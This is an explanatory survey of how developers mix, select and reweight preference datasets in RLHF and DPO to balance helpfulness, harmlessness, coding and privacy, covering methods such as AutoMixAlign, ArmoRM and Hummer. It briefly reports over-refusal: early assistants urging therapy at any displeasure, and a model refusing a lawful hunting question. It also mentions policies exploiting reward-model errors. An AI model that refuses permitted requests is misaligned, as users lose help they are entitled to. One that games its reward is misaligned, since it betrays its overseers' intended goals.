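# Limits of mixing and reweighting preference data to balance competing objectives in language models

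## Preference data and competing objectives

Mixing and reweighting preference data are ways of training one language model for several aims at once. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes answers by sampling from those probabilities. Training on large amounts of text makes it fluent but not a good assistant, so developers then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and adjust the model to make the better answer in each pair more probable. "Better" can mean more useful, more truthful or less dangerous, and developers often collect a separate set of comparisons for each meaning. When they pool the sets, they have to decide how much weight to give each set or each comparison.

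The usual list of aims comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that calls a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Qualities like these are called objectives. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest model gives accurate information with matching confidence, so claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A harmless model avoids offensive or discriminatory content and politely refuses to assist in dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues expected the best behaviour to involve "a compromise between" these objectives.

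### One preference pair, from prompt to loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

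Zhou, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a response may win because it is more truthful, more polite or simply shorter. A single preference score merges all these reasons, so nobody can tell from the label which one decided the comparison.

Turning such choices into training requires an assumption about how quality leads to choice. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

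P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Comparisons alone can therefore never establish that either response is good.

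Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores in stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate answers written by people. Next they train a reward model, typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that returns a single number. They choose the reward model's parameters to make the recorded labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Training also includes a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the one produced by the imitation stage. Without this penalty, the language model can learn to write answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

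*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model. The method, DPO for short, rests on a piece of algebra. Write p(A) for the probability that the trained model gives to response A, and p₀(A) for the probability under the reference model. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, p(A) is proportional to p₀(A) × e^(r(A)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the score gives r(A) = β log(p(A)/p₀(A)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one subtracts r(B) from r(A). What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and for a pair in which A is the preferred response the loss is

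loss = −log sigmoid(m), with m = β × [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ].

The margin m is how much more the trained model favours A over B than the reference model did. Before the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with β at 0.1, the margin becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The margin also rises if both responses become less probable and B's probability falls by a larger factor, so a low loss does not mean the model has become likely to write A.

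*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivative of this loss, which shows how strongly each pair affects the model. The effect is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(m), where m is the margin. This factor starts at 0.5, when the margin is 0, and falls to about 0.05 at a margin of 3 or rises to about 0.95 at a margin of −3. DPO therefore weights examples unequally even before a developer adds any weights, and pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the label have little effect.

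### When two objectives disagree

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) discusses a request for the current, battery and wire length needed to ignite a small charge of pyrogen from 25 metres away. Pyrogen is common in fireworks, and the request doesn't show whether the user is planning a display or an attack. OpenAI's o3 supplied the calculation and a list of components. GPT-5, trained under a newer safety scheme, withheld the numbers, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a generic circuit model. An annotator who judged only helpfulness would probably choose o3's answer, and one who judged only harmlessness would choose GPT-5's.

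Two responses form a conflicting pair when two objectives favour different ones. In DPO, the two objectives' labels then push the same margin in opposite directions. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) reports conflict rates from 11.86% to 53.83% in two public datasets, HelpSteer and BeaverTails. Objectives can also support each other. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studied DPO on one objective after another and found that the response-quality objectives of the UltraFeedback dataset showed positive transfer.

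Whether a conflict between objectives appears as contradictory labels on a single pair of responses depends on how the developers gathered the labels. For Anthropic's dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave crowdworkers two jobs. Some asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so training for harmlessness has to treat the other response as the preferred one. The paper measured a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which lies between the two collections of conversations. Because no pair has both kinds of label, a filter that looks for contradictory labels on a single pair cannot find this tension.

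*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Peking University, includes pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so conflicts between the two can be counted directly. Separate questions also seem easier to answer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall verdict, though they still disagreed on about a third of the separate labels.

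With two objectives, there is usually no single best model. Suppose model A scores 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, model B scores 5 and 7, and model C scores 4 and 6. B beats C on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose C on these scores. The scores alone don't determine whether A or B is better, because B is three points higher on harmlessness and three points lower on helpfulness. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The front depends on which models are being compared, and a new model scoring 8 and 7 would displace both A and B. A training method can therefore move a model along the existing front or push the front outwards, and a gain on one objective is not enough to tell which has happened.

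### Mixing, selection and reweighting

A developer who wants a different balance can change the training algorithm or the data. OpenAI changed the algorithm for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues gave each response to a safety-related prompt a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplied them, so that a clearly unsafe answer scored zero however helpful it was. This required two graders and a reinforcement-learning stage that used them. Changing the data is attractive because the developer can keep the same DPO loss for each pair and change only which pairs are included and in what proportion. However, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, count the expertise and computing required among the main drawbacks of data curation.

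People often run together three operations on the data. One formula separates them:

total loss = sum over datasets of [ share of the dataset × average over its kept pairs of (weight of the pair × loss of the pair) ].

Data mixing changes the share of training examples that comes from each preference dataset. A developer might draw 70% from the helpfulness set and 30% from the harmlessness set, regardless of each set's size.

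Data selection usually gives every preference pair a score and discards those below a threshold. In one drastic case, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) started with 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's dataset, used GPT-4o-mini to judge each response, and kept only the 10,931 pairs (11.8%) with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs, because the label marks the safer of two responses and both can be unsafe. Filtering individual pairs also changed the mix of datasets, raising PKU-SafeRLHF's share from 47% to 64%.

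Sample reweighting keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by a number. The weight may differ from pair to pair or apply to a whole dataset. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, used the dataset version as a baseline under the name DPO loss weighting. With L₁ and L₂ as the ordinary DPO losses on two datasets, it minimises

(1 − w) × L₁ + w × L₂

for some w between 0 and 1. Training one model for each of several values of w yields a row of models, from which one can plot an approximate Pareto front. Each loss is an average over its own dataset, so w = 0.5 makes the two sets count equally even if one is nine times as large.

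### Sampling twice as often or weighting twice as much

Weighting a whole dataset has the same effect, on average, as changing its share of the training data. Suppose a developer has 900 helpfulness pairs and 100 harmlessness pairs, and trains on one pair per step. Each pair yields a gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would reduce its loss fastest. Let h be the average gradient for helpfulness pairs and s the average for harmlessness pairs. If the developer doubles the weight of the harmlessness pairs, nine steps in ten use a helpfulness pair and one in ten uses a harmlessness pair at double strength, so the expected step is 0.9h + 0.2s. If the developer instead samples each harmlessness pair twice as often as each helpfulness pair, the effect is the same as having 900 helpfulness pairs and 200 harmlessness pairs. The expected step is then (900h + 200s)/1,100, which equals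 (0.9h + 0.2s)/1.1. The two steps have the same direction, and dividing both weights by 1.1 in the first method gives them the same size.

With doubled weights, harmlessness pairs stay rare but each produces a larger step, while doubled sampling makes them more frequent at the normal step size. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) derives the variance in both cases. Each dataset's squared gradient contributes in proportion to its intended share a under sampling, and to a²/f under weighting, where f is the dataset's actual share of the pool. If all gradients have the same size, the average squared step in the example is 1 under sampling and 1.07 under weighting, a negligible difference. If the harmlessness set's intended share rises to half, weighting gives 2.78, while sampling stays at 1. The expected step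 is the same for both methods, so the excess is all noise.

This kind of noise can change which solution training reaches. In a one-parameter example by An and colleagues, the group that should have counted for 60% made up only 10% of the sample. Weighted training started close to the better of two solutions but jumped to the worse one after a few steps, while resampled training stayed near the better one.

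Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found the same pattern in machine translation, using a large set of English–Czech sentences and a set of English–Romanian sentences about a hundredth of its size. The variance of gradient size between batches was 2.25 under weighting and 0.62 under sampling. Sampling reached a low error on Romanian sooner but was more prone to overfitting the repeated examples. With enough training, both methods reached the same error on held-out data. The algebra carries over to DPO, but the size of the effect may not, because neither paper trained on preference pairs.

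Repetition also takes more computation per pass than weighting. One pass through the 1,000 weighted pairs takes 1,000 loss computations. Doubling the harmlessness set by repetition raises this to 1,100, and repeating it until it matches the helpfulness set raises it to 1,800. However, weighting makes training steps noisier, which may force a smaller learning rate and therefore more passes. If the harmlessness pairs need to count only twice as much, a developer can reasonably choose whichever method is easier to code. When a small harmlessness set has to balance a helpfulness set many times its size, repeated sampling is the steadier choice, as long as the developer watches for overfitting on the repeated pairs.

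## Choosing how much each dataset counts

### Mixtures of helpful and harmless data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used their own comparisons to test how much the proportions matter when preference datasets are pooled. They trained reward models on eleven mixtures, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. They had about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, so they gave every mixture 42,000 comparisons in total. Otherwise, the mixtures with more helpfulness data would also have been larger, making it impossible to separate the effects of composition and size.

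A reward model gets a held-out pair right if it gives the higher score to the response that the annotator preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. Reward models trained on helpfulness alone did far worse than that on harmlessness pairs, and vice versa. To do worse than guessing, a model must have learned preferences that are often opposite to the annotators' on those pairs. For example, a model that has learned to favour detailed, cooperative answers will also favour the detailed answer to a question about planning a bank robbery.

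Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. Their accuracy, averaged over the two test sets, changed steeply near the all-helpfulness and all-harmlessness ends and was almost flat in between. Small models' accuracy peaked more distinctly in the middle. Bai and colleagues suggest that a large model may first classify the conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard. If so, the mixture has to contain enough of each kind of conversation to teach both standards, and the exact ratio matters much less.

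They also kept the data fixed and changed the weights, minimising

helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

for λ between 1 and 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cost the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, 7.4% of accuracy on helpfulness. The largest, with 52 billion, lost 1.5%. A weight of 10 sounds more lopsided than it is, because the main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If each loss is a sum over its comparisons, harmlessness has 31% of the total weight at λ = 1 and 82% at λ = 10. The two objectives count equally at about λ = 2.2.

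Some datasets don't compete this way. When Bai and colleagues mixed their comparisons with a dataset on summary quality, large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

These results concern reward models, but the finished assistant also depends on the mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning. A mix that looks balanced by count can still produce an unbalanced model. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many of their assistants told users to seek therapy whenever the users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think harmlessness was easier to learn because a flat refusal already scores well, so training overshot on harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

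### Weighting by size or equally

For any number of datasets k, the weighted loss is

total loss = a₁ × (sum of losses over dataset 1) + … + a_k × (sum of losses over dataset k),

where the developer chooses the weights a₁ to a_k. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, describe two common choices. Setting every weight to 1 is the same as pooling the data. Each pair counts once, so a dataset counts in proportion to its size. The other choice is to set each weight to 1 divided by the dataset's size, which makes all datasets count equally, as in DPO loss weighting with w = 0.5.

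Pooling weights each dataset by its size, so the balance between objectives depends on whatever determined those sizes. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used all 28,437 of its preference pairs for its Portuguese models, and 70.9% of the pairs came from subsets labelled harmless. The balance can also drift as more data is collected. Bai and colleagues' first batch had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and their second added 52,000 and 2,000. Under pooling, harmlessness would have dropped from 49% of the weight to 31% simply because the crowdworkers' second batch was mostly helpfulness comparisons.

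Equal weighting prevents this drift but ignores how hard each objective is. A dataset that the model learns quickly keeps its full share of training even when there is little left to learn from it, and the model may start to overfit. Equal weighting also depends on how the developer divides the data, so splitting the coding pairs into two datasets makes coding count twice.

### Searching for a better mixture

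The obvious alternative is to try several mixtures and keep the best. At 10% steps, a mixture divides ten equal portions among k datasets, and the number of ways to do this is

(k + 9)! / (10! × (k − 1)!).

If the weights vary in steps of 10%, there are 11 possible mixtures of two datasets, 66 of three and 1,001 of five. With 5% steps, five datasets allow 10,626. Each mixture needs a training run and an evaluation. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) released the results of 460 such runs on mixtures of example answers for models to imitate. The runs took over 13,000 hours of GPU time, or about 28 hours each. At that rate, testing all 1,001 mixtures of five datasets would take roughly 28,000 hours.

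Developers usually try far fewer mixtures than are possible. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the choice of mixture in unusual detail. The prompts for its preference data came from 23 sources in nine groups, including mathematics, coding and safety. If each group's share is set in steps of 10%, there are 43,758 possible mixtures. The developers' baseline was a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 examples. To test one kind of prompt, they combined 50,000 examples from the baseline with 50,000 of that kind. They then used "expert intuition" to design nine mixtures, trained on them and found that these hand-made mixtures beat random sampling.

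They made some of their other decisions less systematically. Early on, they capped WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, at 35% of the prompts, saying that anyone who had read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same. They chose the final version of the model partly by "vibe tests", which means using it and forming an impression.

In one test, adding coding prompts unexpectedly lowered scores on coding benchmarks. The developers had built many of their pairs by taking the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. A model trained on such pairs learns from the differences between the two responses, and a coding prompt doesn't guarantee that they differ in code quality. A dataset's name therefore doesn't reliably show which objective will benefit from giving it a larger share.

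The finished mixture also affected the two model sizes differently. During preference training, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat quality, rose from 42.2 to 69.7, while its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The 7-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its AlpacaEval score, and its safety score stayed about the same.

Other reports describe similar trial and error. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the same half-and-half test on smaller models, for data in an intermediate stage of training that comes before preference training. *EnGRICH* (2026) took the design of its 60,000-pair mixture for a reward model from an earlier paper. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that needed three rounds of training to balance safety and helpfulness. Its developers trained it on example answers, including refusals, and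 afterwards ran a controlled series of six runs in which they raised the share of general data from 10% to 60%. Safety was 100% up to a share of 30%, then 93.8% at 40%, 87.5% at 50% and 93.8% at 60%. Each run was tested on 16 prompts, so the dip at 50% comes from a single answer. A search over mixtures needs evaluations that can detect small differences between neighbouring mixtures, and that takes far more than 16 prompts.

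The best-known companies publish less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that developers rarely specify how they prioritise conflicting objectives, whether through instructions to annotators or weights on the data. For example, Chen and colleagues quote the Llama 3 report, in which Meta's developers write that they "adjust our overall data mix carefully" in each round. The quoted passage doesn't give the proportions or the reasons for them.

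Developers can also test a few mixtures and predict the results of the rest. In *Olmix* (2026), the developers train small models on a set of mixtures whose number grows only in proportion to the number of datasets. For each benchmark, they fit a formula that predicts the result from each dataset's share of the mixture, then solve for the mixture with the best predictions. They used this method throughout Olmo 3's development, although the preference mixture still came from the nine hand-made candidates. Chen and colleagues replace the formula with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested mixture a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. They next test the mixture with the greatest expected benefit relative to its cost.

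Both methods save money by experimenting on small models, but the results may not carry over to large ones. Chen and colleagues warn that a mixture tuned on a small model may contain too few hard reasoning examples, because the small model cannot learn from them. Bai and colleagues found that their small models were much more sensitive to the mixture than their large ones, so a ratio that strongly affects a model with 15 million parameters may have little effect on one with 50 billion.

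Searching for the best shares also leaves the contents of each dataset unchanged. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared five DPO datasets and found that the best composition depends on the task. Its curated mixture outperformed TuluDPO, one of the five, despite being 30% smaller. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) kept 10,000 safety pairs fixed and added up to 5,000 synthetic pairs whose prompts combined several intentions. Harmlessness stayed above 97% while the model's win rate on helpfulness rose to 73%. These gains came from new examples, and reweighting the old ones might never have produced them.

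### Adjusting the weights during training

Corrado and colleagues proposed a method that sets the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever dataset the model is furthest from having learned. The ordinary loss is a poor measure of how much is left to learn, because noisy labels keep it high. Suppose a third of the labels in a harmlessness dataset disagree with the majority effectively at random, compared with 5% in a coding dataset. A model that predicts as well as possible without memorising individual labels still has an average loss of 0.64 on the first and 0.20 on the second. A rule that favoured the dataset with the highest loss would keep favouring the harmlessness dataset long after the model had learned everything it could from it.

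The first step is therefore to find out what loss is attainable. The developer trains a specialist model on each dataset with ordinary DPO, then records the specialist's loss on every pair in that dataset. These numbers become targets for the generalist, the single model that trains on all the datasets. For each pair, the method computes the clipped excess loss:

excess = max(generalist's loss − specialist's loss, 0).

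If the generalist's loss on a pair is 0.60 and the specialist's is 0.40, the excess is 0.20. If their losses on another pair are 0.30 and 0.50, the excess is 0, because clipping sets negative values to 0. The average excess over the two pairs is 0.10, even though both models have the same average loss, so doing better than the specialist on one pair can't make up for doing worse on another. A pair with zero excess also has no effect on the generalist's parameters until the generalist's loss on it rises above the specialist's again.

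The objective is to make the worst dataset as good as possible:

minimise, over the generalist's parameters, the largest average excess of any dataset.

Objectives of this form are called minimax. An equivalent version that is easier to train replaces the largest average excess with a weighted sum of the average excesses. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and they are chosen to make the sum as large as possible. Putting all the weight on the worst dataset does this, so the two versions have the same solution. Training alternates between small changes to the weights, which increase the sum, and small changes to the model, which reduce it.

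In the reweighting version, every dataset supplies the same number of pairs to each batch on average. The method multiplies each dataset's weight by e raised to its average excess in the batch, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two datasets start at 50% each and have excesses of 0.3 and 0.1, their weights move to 55% and 45% after one step. If the excesses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would reach 88% and 12%. In practice, the excess on the favoured dataset shrinks as the model trains on it, which slows the shift. The method also mixes in a small equal share for every dataset so that no weight falls to zero.

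The resampling version draws pairs with probabilities given by the weights and counts each drawn pair equally. A rarely drawn dataset's weight has fewer chances to rise, so the update compensates by dividing the dataset's excess by its current weight.

Corrado and colleagues built a test in which the difference between the reweighting and resampling versions should matter. They combined 10,000 harmlessness pairs with ten copies of a set of 250 coding pairs, treating each copy as a separate dataset. The reweighting version therefore draws a harmlessness pair only one time in eleven, or about 1,136 times in one pass. Its share of non-toxic answers never rose above 90%. The resampling version quickly drew more harmlessness pairs and came close to 100%.

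They also proved that the gap between the resampling version's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. The proof uses ordinary losses instead of excess losses and assumes the training problem has no misleading local solutions. Language model training doesn't meet that assumption, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

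### Comparing the method with the two defaults

Corrado and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model on each of three combinations of datasets. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. They measured coding with MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of Python problems, and harmlessness with Toxigen, scored as the percentage of non-toxic answers. The table gives the averages over the benchmarks for each combination.

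| Training | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.1 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| Weighting by size | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Neither equal sampling nor weighting by dataset size is a safe default. With helpfulness and harmlessness data, equal sampling beat weighting by size by almost four points. Both models gave non-toxic answers more than 99.9% of the time, but equal sampling raised the AlpacaEval score from the starting model's 8.6 to 15.5, while weighting by size lowered it to 6.9. With helpfulness, harmlessness and coding data, equal sampling lost by six points. It was better at following instructions, but it scored 27.7 on MBPP, compared with 50.0 for weighting by size. With only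 helpfulness and coding data, both methods scored below the starting model. Their MBPP scores fell from 49.9 to below 38, even though one of the two datasets was meant to improve coding.

The paper's headline gain of 9.42 points compares the reweighting version with equal sampling on all three kinds of data. A fairer comparison is with the better of the two defaults, because a developer could train both and keep the better model using about as much compute as AutoMixAlign needs. Against the better default, the reweighting version gained 6.3 points on helpfulness and coding, 0.3 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 3.4 on all three.

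The gain of 0.3 is too small to count as evidence, because differences of this size evidently arise by chance. In a follow-up experiment, Corrado and colleagues fixed the weights in both versions of their method at equal values, which makes the two procedures nearly identical. The two versions still averaged 52.1 and 52.6, and scored 13.9 and 9.7 on AlpacaEval.

In the same experiment, equal sampling on all three kinds of data averaged 45.0. Clipping the excess loss while keeping the weights equal raised this to about 52. Adjusting the weights without clipping the training loss had a similar effect, giving 51.4 with resampling and 52.6 with reweighting. Either change alone achieved most of the improvement, probably because both limit overfitting. Without clipping, the generalist's loss on the coding pairs fell below the specialist's within half a pass through the data, and its MBPP score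 ended up below the starting model's. A developer who wants most of the benefit from a simpler method could keep equal weights and skip pairs on which the generalist's loss is already as low as the specialist's.

Averages can also hide a loss on the objective that matters most. On all three kinds of data, the reweighting version had the best average, but 4.1% of its answers on Toxigen were toxic, compared with 0.1% under weighting by size. The resampling version averaged 1.2 points lower than the reweighting version, but only 0.2% of its answers were toxic, so many developers would prefer it.

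The method takes about as much compute as two ordinary DPO runs, however many datasets there are. Each specialist trains only on its own dataset, so training all of them takes as many steps as one run on the whole pool, and the generalist takes the same number again. A grid search over mixing weights for three datasets, in 10% steps, would take 66 runs. The evidence covers only DPO, and Corrado and colleagues caution that their findings may not transfer to reinforcement learning or to training on example answers.

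### What the automation leaves to people

The method treats each dataset as one objective, so people still define the objectives when they divide up the data. If a developer puts medical questions and small talk in one helpfulness dataset, the guarantee for the worst dataset covers only their average. The model could get worse at medicine as long as it got better at small talk. Copying a dataset does less damage than under equal weighting, because the worst excess is the same however many copies there are. But the test with ten copies of the coding data showed that copies can still slow training.

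The method also relies on accurate labels. Subtracting the specialist's loss gives some protection against random errors, since a specialist that cannot predict them has a high loss too. The protection is weaker if the specialist memorises the errors, which is a risk because Corrado and colleagues train each specialist for three passes over the same pairs they use to measure its loss. Subtracting the loss does not protect against errors that annotators share. If they all favour long answers, the specialist learns this preference and sets a low target loss, and the method pushes the generalist to learn the preference too.

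Finally, the method makes sense only if matching every specialist is the right goal. It treats an excess loss of 0.1 on harmlessness the same as one on coding, but a company offering advice to teenagers might care more about harmlessness. A low loss is also only a proxy for good answers. The harmlessness specialist scored 100% on Toxigen but did worse than the starting model on both helpfulness benchmarks, so it is a good model to imitate only for harmlessness.

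The goal can be unreachable when two datasets contain the same pair with opposite labels. Each specialist can have a low loss on that pair, but no single margin gives the generalist a low loss under both labels. A margin of zero minimizes the larger of the two losses, but it leaves the model as undecided about the pair as it was before training. One way to handle such conflicts is to weight pairs individually.

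### Adding a third objective

Teams often have to add data to a mixture they have already settled on. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, studied adding privacy data. They started with 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness pairs and added 269, 538 or 1,076 synthetic pairs, which they call privacy ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. In each synthetic pair, the preferred response kept an invented private identifier secret and the rejected one revealed it. Every model trained for 100 steps regardless of the size of the pool, so the expected share of training on harmlessness pairs fell from 50% without privacy data to 39%, 33% and 24% as the ratio rose.

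More privacy data made the models less likely to produce the secret identifiers. Its effect on harmlessness depended on the model. In a model with 270 million parameters, accuracy on harmlessness pairs fell steadily, from 46.1% with no privacy data to 42.7% at the highest ratio. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it dipped from 44.4% to 43.1% and then rose to 48.9%, with large differences between repeated runs. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs barely changed in either model.

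Yang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could tell which pairs the larger model had trained on, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Adding privacy data improved the overall score from 0.80 to about 0.6 because the privacy pairs scored close to 0.5. At the highest ratio, the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs still scored around 0.81, the same as without privacy data.

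Yang and colleagues conclude that no privacy ratio is best on every measure. The evidence that raising the ratio reduces harmlessness is weak. All the harmlessness accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 150 test pairs, the steady decline in the smaller model amounts to about five pairs. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, adding pairs changed the size of the pool as well as its composition, a problem Bai and colleagues avoided by fixing the total. The study still shows that choosing a ratio is difficult in practice, because the best ratio for one measure was not the best for another, and the pattern in the smaller model was a poor guide to the larger one.

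### Training one model for many balances

A developer can also avoid committing to one balance. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a single model to follow a balance stated in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with its own percentages, and the reward is the sum of the reward models' scores weighted by those percentages. The dataset shares stay the same, but the developer now has to choose which percentages to train on, and this choice proves just as hard to make in advance.

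Lee and colleagues drew the percentages from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to 100%. Its settings determine whether most draws are near an even split or near the extremes. Of three fixed settings, the one that produced mostly near-even splits during training gave the best results for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

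Their solution resembles the opponent in AutoMixAlign. In each round, the method samples percentages, scores the model's responses and shifts the distribution towards the percentages whose responses scored low. The model then trains on percentages from the new distribution. To stop a reward model with a wide range of scores from dominating the shift, the method replaces each score with something close to its rank in the batch.

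With a 7-billion-parameter model, this took 8.95 hours of GPU time, compared with 101.94 hours to train a separate model for each of eleven balances. The single model matched or exceeded the separate ones, and it did at least as well as all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. Unlike AutoMixAlign, the method doesn't subtract what a specialist model could achieve, which may limit it. A balance where high scores are impossible can therefore get extra training even if the model is already doing as well as it can there.

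The percentages in the prompt visibly changed the model's answers. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed deer, ducks and turkeys if all the weight was on helpfulness. At an even split, it added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. This is an example of over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Someone still has to choose the percentages in the prompt when the public uses the model.

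## Scoring examples and selecting among them

A developer can also remove individual pairs, such as those that have wrong labels or help one objective by damaging another. This requires a score for each pair. With a single objective, the score can be the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. With several objectives, each pair has several gaps, possibly with opposite signs, so the developer needs a rule for combining them.

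### ArmoRM and Hummer

Yang and colleagues class two earlier methods from 2024, ArmoRM and Hummer, as data mixing. But ArmoRM scores single responses, while Hummer scores whole datasets.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM to use information that is lost when developers turn ratings into preference pairs. Each response in UltraFeedback has ratings from 1 to 5 on several aspects, but in a preference pair, a 5 against a 1 gets the same label as a 3 against a 2. ArmoRM learns to predict the ratings themselves. It takes a prompt and a response and returns 19 ratings, for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small extra network, the gate, uses only the prompt to give each attribute a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the overall score is the weighted sum of the ratings,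 after a correction for length.

Suppose there are only two attributes, helpfulness and safety. Response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and response B scores 0.3 and 0.9. On a prompt about algebra, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, so A scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.42. On a prompt about explosives, it might reverse those weights, so B scores higher, 0.78 to 0.34.

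On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley-Terry reward model that Wang and colleagues started from scored 83.6, and a model about forty times as large scored 89.3. A drawback of using the overall score to select data is that it can hide conflicts between attributes. A pair in which one response scores higher on every attribute can have the same gap in overall score as a pair in which helpfulness narrowly outweighs safety. The weights also differ from prompt to prompt, which is why *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, uses ArmoRM as its stress test.

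Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, measure conflict directly. Their measure takes a preference dataset divided by objective and returns one number. They train a reward model on the whole dataset and record its accuracy on each objective. Then they make one copy of the model per objective, train each copy further on its own objective, and record how far its accuracy on the others falls. For n objectives,

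conflict = average over objectives i of [ sum over the other objectives of (drop in accuracy after extra training on i)² / (n − 1) ].

If extra helpfulness training lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 points, and extra harmlessness training lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 4 points, the conflict score is the average of the squared drops, (100 + 16)/2 = 58. An increase in accuracy counts as a drop of zero. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data scored 85.0 and UltraFeedback scored 67.2, which correspond to typical drops of about nine and eight percentage points.

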